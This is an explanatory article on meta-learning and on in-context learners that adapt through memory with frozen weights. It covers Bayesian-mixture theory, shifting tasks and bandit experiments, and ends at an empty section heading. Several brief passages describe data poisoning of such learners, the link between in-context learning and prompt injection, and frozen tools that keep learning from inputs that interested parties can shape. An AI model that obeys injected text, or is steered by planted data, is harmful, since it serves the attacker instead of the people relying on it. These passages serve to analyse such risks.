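# Meta-learning on shifting tasks and the in-context learners it produces

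## Learning in weights and learning in activations

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a branch of machine learning in which a system trains on many related tasks so that it learns each new one faster. One version uses a neural network with memory. After enough training on varied tasks, such a network can keep improving at a new task with its weights fixed. Two researchers proved in 1990 that this was possible in principle, and a group showed in 2001 that ordinary training could produce it. In 2016, two teams extended it to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards. Large language models do something similar when they learn a task from a few examples in a prompt.

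### Weights and memory

The weights of a neural network are the strengths of the connections between its units. Training adjusts them in small steps, usually by gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the error. They stay fixed when the network runs outside training. The activations are the values of the units, and they change with each input. A network without memory does not keep its activations after each answer, so anything it has learned must be stored in the weights.

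A network with memory can also learn in its activations. A recurrent network feeds some of its activations, called its hidden state, back into itself at the next step, so it retains a trace of earlier inputs. A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, can access a window of past inputs, called its context, each time it produces an output. In *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) treat the context as a "verbose" memory because it stores every observation so far, while a hidden state stores a summary.

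Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, write the arrangement as a single function:

(πₜ, mₜ) = f(xₜ₋₁, mₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ₋₁ is the latest observation, mₜ₋₁ the memory before the step, πₜ the new prediction or choice, and mₜ the updated memory. The weights determine f, so freezing them fixes f. The memory m keeps changing, and behaviour changes with it.

Suppose a program forecasts flips of a coin of unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best forecast of heads is (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2). This gives 1/2 before any flips and 9/12, or 0.75, after ten flips with eight heads. To an observer, the program would appear to have learned something about the coin, though only its two counters have changed and its code is the same. An in-context learner is a network that works like this program, with the rule in its frozen weights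 and the counters in its memory, except that the rule came from training rather than from a programmer.

Two learning processes run at different speeds. Slow meta-training changes the weights over thousands of tasks or more, while fast adaptation changes the memory within one task. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) calls these the outer loop and the inner loop, and illustrates them with an imagined robot cook. A robot trained in a single kitchen learns that kitchen, while one trained across many can learn how to find its way around a new one, including where people tend to keep the pots. Training across many kitchens takes much more data, and the resulting learning procedure is fitted to the kind of kitchen it was trained on, so it may do worse elsewhere.

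### One cycle of meta-training

The standard small example is the bandit, a repeated choice among options ("arms") with unknown payoffs, where the learner sees only the payoff of the arm it picked. The name comes from slot machines. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Reinforcement Learn*, trained a small recurrent network of the type called long short-term memory (LSTM), with 48 hidden units, on bandits with two arms. Their procedure went like this:

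1. Draw a task. The training program picks a probability of paying out for each arm, uniformly between 0 and 1, and holds both fixed for 100 pulls. The network never sees these numbers.
2. Reset the memory. The hidden state goes back to its starting value, so nothing about the previous bandit lingers.
3. Act. The network outputs a probability for each arm, and the program draws one pull accordingly.
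4. Feed back the result. The next input contains the arm just pulled, the reward it paid and the number of the pull. Steps 3 and 4 alternate until the 100 pulls are over.
5. Update the weights. A conventional reinforcement learning algorithm makes choices that paid better than expected more likely in future.
6. Go back to step 1 with a new pair of arms. Wang and colleagues did this for 20,000 rounds, then set the learning rate to zero and tested the frozen network on 300 new bandits.

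Because the draw in step 1 is hidden and the left arm is the better one in about half of the bandits, no fixed preference earns more than chance. The network can earn more only if its weights encode some way of using the feedback from step 4, and a later section gives the proof that this pressure favours something close to statistical inference. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance.

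The cycle is simpler for prediction. The network assigns a probability to each possible next symbol, the true symbol arrives, and the training program computes a loss of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave that symbol. The loss is about 0.1 if p was 0.9 and about 2.3 if p was 0.1. The network's outputs don't affect what it sees next. A bandit player, by contrast, learns about an arm only by pulling it (unless the arms are related), so it has to use some pulls to explore. For bandits, meta-training therefore has to produce a way of exploring as well as a way of updating.

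Researchers usually score these learners by regret, the loss relative to a stated benchmark. For a bandit over T pulls it is

R = Σₜ (μ* − μₐₜ)

where μ* is the average payoff of the best arm and μₐₜ that of the arm pulled at time t. If the arms pay 0.7 and 0.4 on average and the learner gives 20 of its 100 pulls to the worse one, its regret is 20 × 0.3 = 6. In prediction tasks Genewein and colleagues use the extra log loss over a forecaster that knows the true source. When payoffs move, the best arm may differ from one pull to the next and the benchmark has to move too, a version that usually goes by the name of dynamic regret.

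From here on, an episode means the stretch of experience between memory resets. Wang and colleagues use the word this way, and call each single pull a "trial". *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016), which appeared in the same month, uses the two words in almost the reverse way. Its "trial" is a series of "episodes" in one environment, and the hidden state carries over between episodes and resets only between trials. "The agent adapts across episodes" can therefore mean opposite things in the two papers.

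### Three things called "shift"

The word "shift" covers three situations in this literature, and a result about one of them can easily pass for a result about another.

In the mildest kind of shift, tasks differ only between episodes. Each episode brings a new pair of arms, which stay the same throughout, and the memory starts empty. This is the basic set-up of the 2016 papers, and the cycle above trains for it directly. Every observation in memory is evidence about the current task, so more memory is generally better.

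Learning is harder when the rule changes within an episode. Suppose the left arm pays 80% of the time and the right arm 20%, and after fifty pulls they swap without notice. The memory is now full of evidence for the wrong arm. Fixed-weight learners can be trained to handle this if their training episodes contain such changes. Wang and colleagues included "restless" bandits whose payoffs changed quickly in some episodes and slowly in others, and the network could tell which kind it was in only from the rewards. Genewein and colleagues trained networks on streams of zeros and ones whose underlying bias jumped at unannounced points. The same training method works here because they define a task as an entire sequence, including the points where the bias switches. Step 1 therefore draws a schedule of changes instead of a fixed rule, and the other steps stay the same.

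Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of how such learners cope with change, that a model can generalise well to new stable tasks and still fail when a task changes halfway through. Conversely, a learner may follow recurring changes in a narrow family of environments but fail outside it. They also warn that if the tester clears the history at the change point, a benchmark measures how fast the model picks up a new task, but not whether it can discount old evidence that is still in memory with the new.

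The remaining case is a change in the task distribution, meaning the set of tasks used in training and the probability of each. A network might train on bandits whose arms are always opposites (one pays with probability p, the other with 1 − p) and then meet bandits whose arms are unrelated. Its learned rule takes a loss on the left arm as evidence that the right arm pays well, which is no longer true. If the distribution changes during meta-training, the weight updates can adapt to the change, but slowly. Ortega and colleagues called the usual assumption of a fixed distribution restrictive and unrealistic, and noted that versions with a changing one were under-explored. If the distribution changes after the weights are frozen, only the memory can adapt, and it does so by a rule fitted to the old tasks. Genewein and colleagues state that optimal performance is then no longer guaranteed.

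*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that early agents did well only on tasks like the ones they trained on. One hypothesis is that they identified the training task most similar to the new one and then acted as if they were doing that task. Later agents generalise considerably further, and the survey lists the reason as an open problem.

The designer partly chooses the boundary between the last two kinds of shift. A drift that the designer foresees and simulates can be included in the training episodes, which prepares the frozen learner for it. Kinds of change missing from the training tasks remain outside what the learner is prepared for.

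### From a theorem to reinforcement learning

In *Fixed-weight networks can learn*, Cotter and Conwell (1990) proved that recurrent networks with fixed weights can approximate algorithms that learn by changing weights. They concluded that a system may show learning behaviour without changing its synapses. To demonstrate this, they took a network that learned by backpropagation, the usual way of computing weight changes from errors, and converted it into a fixed-weight network.

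An ordinary connection multiplies a signal x by a weight W, and a learning rule computes the new W from the old W, the signals at either end and the error. The conversion replaces this rule with a small recurrent network that approximates it, and the current value of W circulates in that network's loop as a signal. It also replaces the connection with a unit that multiplies x by this signal. The original weight is now an activation, and the weights of the enlarged network hold the learning rule. Younger, Conwell and Cotter (1999) developed this into a design method in *Fixed-weight on-line learning* and compared the knowledge in the signal loops to short-term memory in animals.

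The learning rules of these networks were designed. Sepp Hochreiter, Steven Younger and Peter Conwell took the step to networks that acquire their learning rule through training. Their 2001 paper *Learning to Learn Using Gradient Descent* trained recurrent networks by backpropagation on series of related tasks. At each step the network received the new input and the correct answer to the previous one. In a companion paper, *Meta-Learning with Backpropagation* (Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell, 2001), they reason that any recurrent network, even one with random weights, is already a learning algorithm, though "a very inefficient learning machine", and that gradient descent on its weights improves the algorithm.

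Their simplest test used the sixteen Boolean functions of two arguments, such as AND, OR and XOR. The training data presented 100 functions in random order, each for 256 examples, and the network went through the whole set 800 times. Afterwards, its error jumped whenever a new function began and fell again within about ten examples. Of the recurrent designs they tried, only the LSTM succeeded fully. Four of its memory cells formed a binary code that identified the current function. Much of the "learning" here was therefore recognition of a familiar function. That works for a family of sixteen but not for a continuous family such as quadratic functions, for which the memory cells carried continuous values.

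All of this was supervised learning, with the right answer supplied one step late. In 2016, Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues independently removed those answers. They fed back only the last action and its reward, so the network had to find good actions for itself. On bandit problems, both teams got results close to those of algorithms designed for the task. Wang and colleagues stressed that the learned procedure can be quite unlike the algorithm that trained it, with its own learning rate and way of exploring. The title *RL²* refers to these two levels of learning, in which a slow reinforcement learner produces a fast one.

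### After the freeze

These experiments were designed to produce networks that learn, but the ingredients are ordinary and can come together without anyone intending it. Ortega and colleagues describe "spontaneous meta-learning", in which a network trains on one long stream of data and no designer ever defines a set of tasks. A network with finitely many memory states must return to at least one of them repeatedly. If the stream is divided at each return to that state, the pieces look like episodes, because each starts from the same memory while the source of the data is in a different condition. Training on a long enough window of such a stream then amounts to meta-training. The argument is about idealised finite machines and does not show how strong the effect is in any real product. The developer has little control over what kind of learner emerges, and Ortega and colleagues call such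 undesirable results an open problem in AI safety.

A vendor might train a model to score card payments for fraud on years of changing payment data, freeze its weights, and sell it as a fixed tool. That description is accurate if the model scores each payment in isolation. But if it also keeps the last few thousand payments in memory, along with which ones turned out to be fraudulent, its score on Friday may depend on what customers and thieves did earlier that week, through a rule that nobody wrote down. An operator could check for this with a test that Run and Ding propose for research agents: hold the current input fixed, change the history, and see whether the output moves in the direction the new history implies. If it does, the tool is still learning, and the operator needs to know what it learns from data it receives after the sale, some of which will come from people with a stake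 in the score.

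## Theory: why training on many tasks produces inference

Meta-training lowers a loss without explicitly using the probability of each task. Yet the predictor with the lowest possible average loss weighs the tasks by how well they fit the data so far and bases its forecasts on those weights. The proof is short and depends on the predictor not being told which task the training program drew.

### Training data as a mixture

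Suppose there are two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 10% of the time. For each training sequence, the program picks one of them at random. Two heads in a row have probability 0.81 under coin A and 0.01 under coin B, so over the whole of training a share ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.41 of the sequences open that way. In general, if ψ(τ) is the probability of drawing task τ, and τ(x) the probability that this task generates the sequence x, then the network meets x with probability

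ξ(x) = Σ ψ(τ) τ(x)

where the sum runs over all tasks. Statisticians call ξ a Bayesian mixture.

The formula looks like a fixed average, but the predictions it implies change with the data. Half of all sequences open with a head and 41% open with two, so after one head the chance of another is 0.41 / 0.5 = 0.82. Bayes' rule gives the same number by a longer route: one head raises the probability of coin A from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. For any history h,

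ξ(next | h) = Σ w(τ | h) τ(next | h), with w(τ | h) = ψ(τ) τ(h) / ξ(h)

The weights w are the probabilities of the tasks after seeing h. Ortega and colleagues (2019) describe the training samples as already filtered by Bayes' rule. A network that fits how often each continuation follows each history therefore fits the output of Bayesian inference, even though nobody computed a posterior.

Now take any predictor ρ, and let ρ(x) be the probability it gives to the whole sequence x. Its log loss on x is −log ρ(x). On average over the training data, it exceeds the loss of the mixture by

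E[−log ρ(x) + log ξ(x)] = Σ ξ(x) log(ξ(x) / ρ(x)) = KL(ξ‖ρ)

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative. Since log z is at most z − 1, −KL(ξ‖ρ) = Σ ξ(x) log(ρ(x) / ξ(x)) is at most Σ (ρ(x) − ξ(x)), which is at most zero. Equality requires ρ(x) = ξ(x) for every sequence that can occur. So the mixture is the unique best predictor, and any other predictor's average loss is higher by this divergence. For example, a predictor that answers ½ on both of the first two flips has an average loss 0.22 higher because it ignores the result of the first flip.

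The derivation also covers the streams with change points that Genewein and colleagues used, because each schedule of changes counts as one task. The network does not have to store the weights w, since only its outputs enter the loss. This is usually called amortized inference, because the computation is done in advance during training and the frozen network then produces the answer directly. A later review, *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2026), applies the same argument to large language models, on the grounds that predicting the next word across very varied text is also training on many tasks.

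### What the network needs

The proof identifies the best predictor, but a real network may not learn it. Genewein and colleagues name two conditions for learning it. Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the mixture's predictions (realizability), and training must find that setting (convergence).

A network without memory fails the first condition however large it is. Genewein and colleagues call a model memoryless if its forecast at step t may depend on t but not on earlier observations. On data from coin A, the mixture's forecast of heads tends to 0.9 as evidence for A accumulates, and on data from coin B it tends to 0.1. A memoryless model gives the same forecast at step t in both cases, so it cannot approach both 0.9 and 0.1. Genewein and colleagues prove the result more generally, for any class of tasks containing two whose average predictions stay apart. With the two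 coins, a memoryless model can do no better than forecast ½ at every step, which gives a loss of 0.69 per flip, compared with 0.33 for a model that has identified the coin.

The argument also applies to models that see only a fixed window of recent observations, though a longer window allows a better approximation. With a window of three flips, coin A shows two or more tails 2.8% of the time, and the model would then favour the wrong coin even after a million flips.

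The amount of memory needed depends on the tasks. Ten coin flips have 1,024 possible sequences, but if the coin's bias stays fixed, the order of the flips carries no information about it, so the memory only has to distinguish the eleven possible counts of heads. Ortega and colleagues point out that if the tasks have no regularities of this kind, the number of cases to distinguish grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

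Convergence is less certain, since the proof doesn't show that gradient descent reaches the minimum. The evidence for it is mostly experimental, starting with Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (covered in a later section). For finite training sets, there is some theory. Wakayama and Suzuki (2025), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, split the error of an in-context learner into two parts. The first, the Bayes gap, is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor. The second is the uncertainty about the task that remains given the examples so far, which no amount of pretraining removes. For a model with m learned features, trained on N prompts of p examples each, their bound on the gap is roughly m/(pN) + 1/N, plus a term that shrinks as m grows. Longer prompts therefore help only up to a point,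 because the 1/N term depends only on the number of prompts. The result assumes squared error and a simplified transformer that averages over its examples and ignores their order, so it applies to a stable task but not to a stream whose rule changes halfway.

### Two coins, with and without switching

The proof doesn't determine what kind of learner results, because that depends on ψ. For example, coins A and B could again be equally likely at the start, and ten heads could then come up.

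If the coin never changes, each head multiplies the odds on A by 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, and each tail divides them by 9. After ten heads the odds are 9¹⁰ to 1, or about 3.5 billion to 1. If the coin has in fact just changed to B, it takes ten tails to bring the odds back to even. The forecast of heads barely moves from 0.9 until shortly before the tenth tail.

Now suppose that training included switches, with a 10% chance of changing to the other coin before every flip except the first. After each flip, Bayes' rule still gives the updated probability p that the coin is A. Before the next flip, p becomes 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) to account for a possible switch.

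The first head takes the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9, and the chance of a switch lowers it to 0.82. The second head raises it to 0.976, which falls to 0.881 before the third flip. After several more heads the value just after a flip levels off at 0.986, or about 0.99. Then the tails begin:

- Before the first tail, the probability of A is 0.9 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.889.
- After it, the probability is (0.889 × 0.1) / (0.889 × 0.1 + 0.111 × 0.9) = 0.47.
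- Before the second tail, it is 0.9 × 0.471 + 0.1 × 0.529 = 0.477.
- After it, it is (0.477 × 0.1) / (0.477 × 0.1 + 0.523 × 0.9) = 0.09.

| Flips seen | No switching: odds on A | No switching: forecast of heads | 10% switching: probability of A | 10% switching: forecast of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten heads | 3.5 billion to 1 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| Then one tail | 387 million to 1 | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
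| Then two tails | 43 million to 1 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

A tail divides the odds of A by 9 in both cases, but the cases differ in how high the odds can get beforehand. With a 10% chance of a switch, the probability of A before a flip never exceeds 0.9, however many heads came before. The odds are then at most 9 to 1, so a single tail brings them to even or below.

The switching learner recovers quickly when the coin changes, but it also overreacts to stray tails. Coin A lands tails one time in ten, and after each of these tails the learner's forecast falls to about a half although nothing has changed. If the coin is fixed, the learner that allows for no switching predicts better. Each learner is optimal for the training data that would produce it, and no setting is best for both. Someone who plants two false tails in the data can also reverse the switching learner's forecast. Genewein and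 colleagues suggest that the mechanisms that let large models pick up a task from context plausibly also make them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads.

### From prediction to exploration

For bandits, training aims to maximize the average total reward over the task distribution, and the policy that does so is Bayes-optimal by definition. Such a policy explores, even though it gets no reward for exploration itself.

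Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 0.6, while a second arm gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability. With one pull left, the first arm is better, because the second gives 0.5 on average. With ten pulls left, trying the second arm first earns 10 if it is the good kind. If it is the bad kind, the player switches to the first arm and earns 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 from the remaining pulls. The average is 7.7, compared with 6 for never trying the second arm. Training that rewards the total over the episode therefore favours testing the second arm early but not at the end.

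Ortega and colleagues also give a second recipe, which relies on an expert that knows the hidden task and would always pull the better arm. The network chooses its own actions, and the loss measures how much probability it gave to the expert's choice. A network that minimizes this loss picks each arm with the probability that the arm is the best one, which is called Thompson sampling. In the example above, it would try the unknown arm half of the time, even on the last pull, when the information is no longer useful. Thompson sampling predicts the expert best, but it does not necessarily earn the most reward.

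Training a network to maximize reward is harder, because a policy that stops trying an arm too early gets no data that would correct the mistake. Ortega and colleagues start with nearly random actions and slowly reduce the randomness, so that the network tries options that look poor before it settles on one. This makes settling too early less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Why a model must not treat its own actions as evidence

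Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) show in *Shaking the foundations* why, in general, a sequence model trained on recordings of experts fails when it acts by sampling what the expert would probably do next.

Ortega and colleagues' smallest example has two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model trains on recordings that don't show what the expert knew. When the model watches the expert open a box, it is right to predict a prize with certainty, because the expert's choice reveals where the prize is. When the model chooses for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It still predicts a prize with certainty, because every opened box in the recordings held one, but the true chance is one half. They call this error a self-delusion.

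The error lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. After an action a and an outcome o, the weight of task τ is proportional to

ψ(τ) × P(a | τ) × P(o | τ, a)

The middle factor is the probability of the action if τ is the task. It belongs there when someone who knew the task chose the action. When the model chose the action without knowing the task, the action carries no information about the task, so the factor must be removed, but the outcome is still evidence about the task. In causal inference, the model's own action is an intervention, written do(a), rather than an observation.

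A five-armed bandit shows how badly the extra factor can mislead the model. The expert pulls the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. If the model treats its own pull as the expert's, pulling an arm multiplies the odds that this arm is the best, relative to any other arm, by 0.6 / 0.1 = 6. A failure to pay should divide those odds by 3, so the odds double even when the arm pays nothing. In one sample run the model pulled the same wrong arm 19 times out of 20 and won five times. Two of the three runs with the extra factor settled on a wrong arm, while all three runs without it ended mostly on the right one. The doubling follows from the probabilities above, but six runs are only an illustration of its effect.

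Meta-training by trial and error, as in the 2016 experiments, avoids the problem. The network generates the actions in its training data and is never given the task, so an action carries no information about the task beyond the history that led to it. For learning from an expert, Ortega and colleagues propose a method they call counterfactual teaching. The network samples its own action, which goes into its memory and determines what happens next. The expert then reveals what it would have done, the loss compares the two, and the training program discards the expert's action. This requires an expert who is available during training. With only a fixed set of recordings, the method fails as soon as the network does something the expert did not, because the recording doesn't contain what would have followed. Substituting another recording that begins with the network's action doesn't help, because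 it may come from a different task. In 2021 they called this an open problem that more recordings would not solve.

The delusion matters little when observations quickly reveal the task. It is more serious for a language model trained on the writing of people whose knowledge and intentions it cannot observe, because the model's own sentences enter its context in the same form as theirs. If the next round of training data also includes its output, retraining reinforces the mistakes.

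### Average and worst case

These optimality results all hold on average over the task distribution. Adversarial online learning sets a stricter standard, requiring the learner to do well on every sequence, including one that an opponent has designed to defeat it. A typical method combines the advice of n forecasters, giving less weight to those that have done badly. If each loss is between 0 and 1, the method's expected regret against the best single forecaster after T rounds is at most √(T ln n / 2). The bound requires no assumption about where the data come from. With ten forecasters and 1,000 rounds, it is about 34.

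The exact Bayesian mixture has a guarantee of this kind as well. Since ξ(x) is a sum that includes the term ψ(τ)τ(x), it is at least as large as that term, and therefore

−log ξ(x) ≤ −log τ(x) + log(1/ψ(τ))

This bound holds for every sequence x and every task τ. With two equally likely coins, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the better coin by at most log 2, or about 0.69, even if an adversary chooses the flips.

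The guarantee limits the learner's loss only relative to the tasks in its mixture. On ten heads followed by ten tails, either coin alone loses 24.1 in total, and so does the mixture of the two fixed coins. Its regret relative to those coins is therefore zero, although a forecaster that knew about the switch would lose only 2.1. The mixture that allows for switching includes "A for ten flips, then B for ten" among its tasks, so the same inequality limits its loss to 7.0. A different problem arises when the true source is not in the class. If the coin is fair, the learner with two fixed coins keeps swinging between near-certainty in A and near-certainty in B, and its loss approaches 1.2 per flip, while a constant forecast of ½ would lose 0.69.

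Even this guarantee does not extend to a trained network. The inequality requires the network to match ξ on every sequence, but training weights errors on each sequence by how often it occurs. Under the mixture of fixed coins, ten heads followed by ten tails has a probability of about 1 in 29 billion, so the training loss hardly constrains what the network does on that sequence, yet an opponent can produce it every time. Genewein and colleagues note that many of the exact algorithms they use for comparison have robustness bounds, but that "no formal guarantees can be provided" for the networks trained to imitate them.

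In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) worked out how large the damage can be within the task class itself. Let η be the network's excess training loss KL(ξ‖ρ), in bits. Averaged over tasks, the network's total squared prediction error exceeds the mixture's by at most 0.69η, but on a single task of prior probability w, the excess can be of order η/w. In their construction, one rare task always produces an opening of probability q, and the predictor replaces its next η/q forecasts with 50/50 guesses. If q is one in a million, an excess loss of 0.01 bits allows 10,000 ruined forecasts in a row. The theorem shows that such predictors exist, so a good average score cannot rule them out, but it leaves open whether gradient descent tends to produce them.

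The same mathematics suggests a remedy for tasks that a designer knows are important, which is to give them a larger share of training. If a family of tasks makes up a share λ of training, the approximation term in its bound is of order η/λ, so raising the share from one in a million to one in a hundred shrinks the term by a factor of 10,000.

For agents that act, a situation can be rare in training because the task is rare or because the agent seldom chose the actions involved. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, extends Li and Teng's analysis to this case and finds that the effects of the two kinds of rarity can multiply. If a task makes up one in a thousand training episodes, and the training policy followed a certain course of action one time in a hundred, errors on that course in that task can grow by a factor of 100,000. This full factor applies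 when the history has already revealed the task. If the tasks look alike until the forecast in question, the factor is only 100.

In the extreme case, the agent has never tried the action. In Suwandi's example, a safe option gives a reward 50% of the time, and an untried option gives one 90% of the time, but the model predicts 10% for the untried option. The model's training loss is still perfect, because the training policy always took the safe option. A planner that relies on the model will keep taking the safe option, so it will get 0.4 less reward per round on average and never observe the outcome that would show the model is wrong. If the model instead overestimates the reward from an untried action, the planner will tend to choose that action.

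Designers can train for something other than the average loss. Ortega and colleagues observe in the 2019 report that minimizing an expected loss ignores how widely the losses vary, which makes the learned strategies brittle when the model of the world is wrong. They suggest adjusting the task probabilities during training so that tasks the learner handles badly come up more often. Other researchers train networks to minimize regret directly, and a later section describes their experiments.

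## Experiments with small agents on bandits and control tasks

The mathematics identifies the best possible learner for a set of tasks, but only experiments can show how close a small network comes to it with ordinary training. Bandits are a good place to start because statisticians have spent decades designing strategies for them, so there are strong ones to compare a trained network with. Wang and colleagues and Duan and colleagues published the first such comparisons for learning from reward in 2016.

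### Bandits with fixed payoffs

Wang and colleagues first took the bandits with two independent arms described earlier and compared their frozen network with three standard methods:

- The Gittins index scores each arm by its record so far plus the value of what further pulls might reveal, and the player pulls the arm with the highest score. It is Bayes-optimal for endless play in which later payoffs count for steadily less.
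- UCB, short for upper confidence bound, adds a bonus to each arm's average payoff, with a larger bonus for arms it has pulled less, and pulls the arm with the highest total.
- Thompson sampling draws a random guess at each arm's payoff from the current probabilities and pulls the arm with the highest guess.

The network had less regret than UCB and Thompson sampling but more than the Gittins index, as expected of a learner close to the optimum. UCB doesn't use the fact that payoffs are uniform between 0 and 1, and Thompson sampling doesn't account for how many pulls remain. A network fitted to both facts could therefore beat them.

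Wang and colleagues' bandit curves average the best 5 of 100 training runs, each with a randomly chosen learning rate and discount factor. They chose the five runs by their scores on half of the test episodes and plotted their results on the other half, so lucky test scores don't inflate the curves. But a typical run may do worse than the curves show.

In the next experiment, the left arm paid with probability p and the right arm with probability 1 − p. The two probabilities were 0.9 and 0.1 in the easy version, 0.75 and 0.25 in the medium one, and 0.6 and 0.4 in the hard one. In a fourth version, p could be anywhere between 0 and 1. Agents trained on these linked arms did about as well on them as the Gittins index. They did better than the agent trained on independent arms, where a loss on the left arm gave no information about the right.

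The ranking reversed on independent arms, where every agent trained on pairs of arms whose payout probabilities sum to one did worse. Suppose the left arm pays 70% of the time. Under the training rule, the right arm must pay 30% of the time, so the agent avoids it. If the arms' probabilities are instead independent and uniform, the right arm is better in 30% of such bandits, but the agent rarely discovers this.

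Agents trained on the medium version did at least as well on hard bandits as agents trained on the hard version, and sometimes slightly better. Agents trained on the hard version did poorly on the others. Training on hard bandits probably failed to find the optimal strategy, since a single reward there is weak evidence of whether the choice was right. A mismatch of priors can't explain the results, because all four versions have the same optimal strategy. A win on the left and a loss on the right are equally strong evidence for the left arm, so the best player always pulls the arm favored by more of the results so far, whatever p is. An agent that had learned this rule on hard bandits would have done well on easy ones too.

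None of these tasks required giving up reward for information, so Wang and colleagues built a bandit that did, with eleven arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms paid 5 and the other nine paid 1. The eleventh paid between 0.1 and 1, and its payoff encoded which arm paid 5. A payoff of 0.2, for example, meant that arm 2 paid 5. On the first pull, the eleventh arm pays 0.55 on average and any other arm pays 1.4. A player who pulls the eleventh arm first and then keeps pulling the arm that pays 5 earns 20.55 on average, while a player who tries the other ten one by one and stays with the arm that pays 5 once it is found earns 11.

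The network learned the better strategy of pulling the informative arm first. Thompson sampling did worse because it searched among the possible targets, even when it had the true prior, and UCB did worse still because it tried every arm once. However, the informative arm was always number eleven, so the network could store "pull eleven first" in its weights and needed its memory only to respond to the payoff. The experiment shows that meta-training can teach an agent to give up reward for information when the same arm always provides it, but not that the agent would recognise an informative arm in a new place.

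### The restless bandit

The restless bandits come closest to a non-stationary stream. The arms again had opposite payoff probabilities, which jumped rarely in some 100-pull episodes and often in others.

A player here has to settle how much a new result should count against the old ones. The Rescorla–Wagner rule, a classic model of animal learning, puts this in one number. After a reward r, the estimated value V of the chosen arm becomes

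V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose V is 0.8 and the arms then swap. With α = 0.5, a single loss takes the estimate down to 0.4. With α = 0.1 it takes five losses to get below 0.5. As with the two coins, the setting that recovers faster from a change also overreacts to stray results.

The frozen network had less regret than UCB, Thompson sampling, and a Rescorla–Wagner learner with its learning rate α fixed at 0.5, the best single value for the whole mixture. To find out whether the network updated faster in volatile episodes, Wang and colleagues fitted Rescorla–Wagner models to its choices, as psychologists do with test subjects. They grouped the episodes into blocks of ten that were either all quiet or all volatile, and found the parameters that made the recorded choices most probable. One model held α at 0.5 throughout, and another let it differ between blocks, with a statistical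 penalty for the extra parameters.

The model with a varying learning rate described the network better, and the fitted rates were higher in volatile blocks. A fitting procedure can produce such patterns by itself, so the same analysis was run on choices made by the Rescorla–Wagner learner, whose rate is constant. For that learner, the varying-rate model did no better. The difference in rates therefore comes from the network's behaviour.

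The regret comparison is weaker evidence than the fit. Thompson sampling assumed the same volatility in every episode, the Rescorla–Wagner learner had a fixed learning rate, and the standard form of UCB is designed for fixed payoffs, so none of the three could adjust to the kind of episode it was in. The agent's lower regret shows that adjusting helps, but a fair test of optimality would need a Bayesian player that infers the volatility during each episode. Both kinds of episode also appeared in training, so the result is little evidence of how the agent would perform at speeds of change it wasn't trained on.

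The follow-up, *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson, Botvinick and co-authors, 2018), tested a similar network on a task from an experiment on people, in which calm and volatile periods alternate within a single episode, with no reset between them. Human participants had learned faster in the volatile periods. The network did too, with its weights frozen, and 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Its fitted learning rates were orders of magnitude above 0.00005, the learning rate used to train its weights.

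The 2018 paper mainly presents a theory of the brain. In this theory, dopamine, a chemical signal of unexpected reward, slowly adjusts the connections of the prefrontal cortex, and the activity of this region then carries out a faster learning procedure of its own. In one of the paper's six simulations, the network chose between two targets whose payoffs changed from time to time. Like monkeys on the same task, it chose each target roughly in proportion to the reward it yielded. The simulations were meant to reproduce qualitative patterns, and they make the theory plausible without ruling out other explanations of the same recordings.

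### Planning, and learning from one example

Neuroscientists use the two-step task to tell planning from habit. One action leads to room A 75% of the time and to room B otherwise, and the other action does the reverse. One room gives a reward 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the better room changes between episodes. Suppose the learner takes the first action, happens to reach room B, and is rewarded there. A habitual learner, which repeats whatever was followed by reward, will take the first action again, while a planning learner, which uses the odds of reaching each room, will switch to the second action because it usually leads to B.

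The network in the 2016 experiments switched, although the algorithm that trained it involves no planning. Wang and colleagues suspected that the network did not look ahead either, and that its weights held a rule such as "after a reward in B, take the second action". Such a rule could work because the odds of reaching each room never changed.

Another experiment copied Harry Harlow's 1949 work with monkeys. The agent saw two unfamiliar photographs on a simulated screen and chose one by turning towards it. One photograph gave a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1, and the same pair came back for up to ten rounds, swapping sides at random. The agent had to guess in the first round. From the second round on, a successfully trained agent always chose the rewarded photograph, whether its guess had been right or wrong, even with photographs that never appeared in training. Even with the best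 settings, only 43% of training runs of a two-layer recurrent network reached the top score, compared with 26% for a single-layer network.

In the control described earlier, Wang and colleagues withheld the reward from the network's input, and the network performed at chance on both the easiest bandit with opposite arms and the two-step task. The improvement within an episode therefore cannot come from a fixed sequence of choices.

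### RL² and the limits of trial and error

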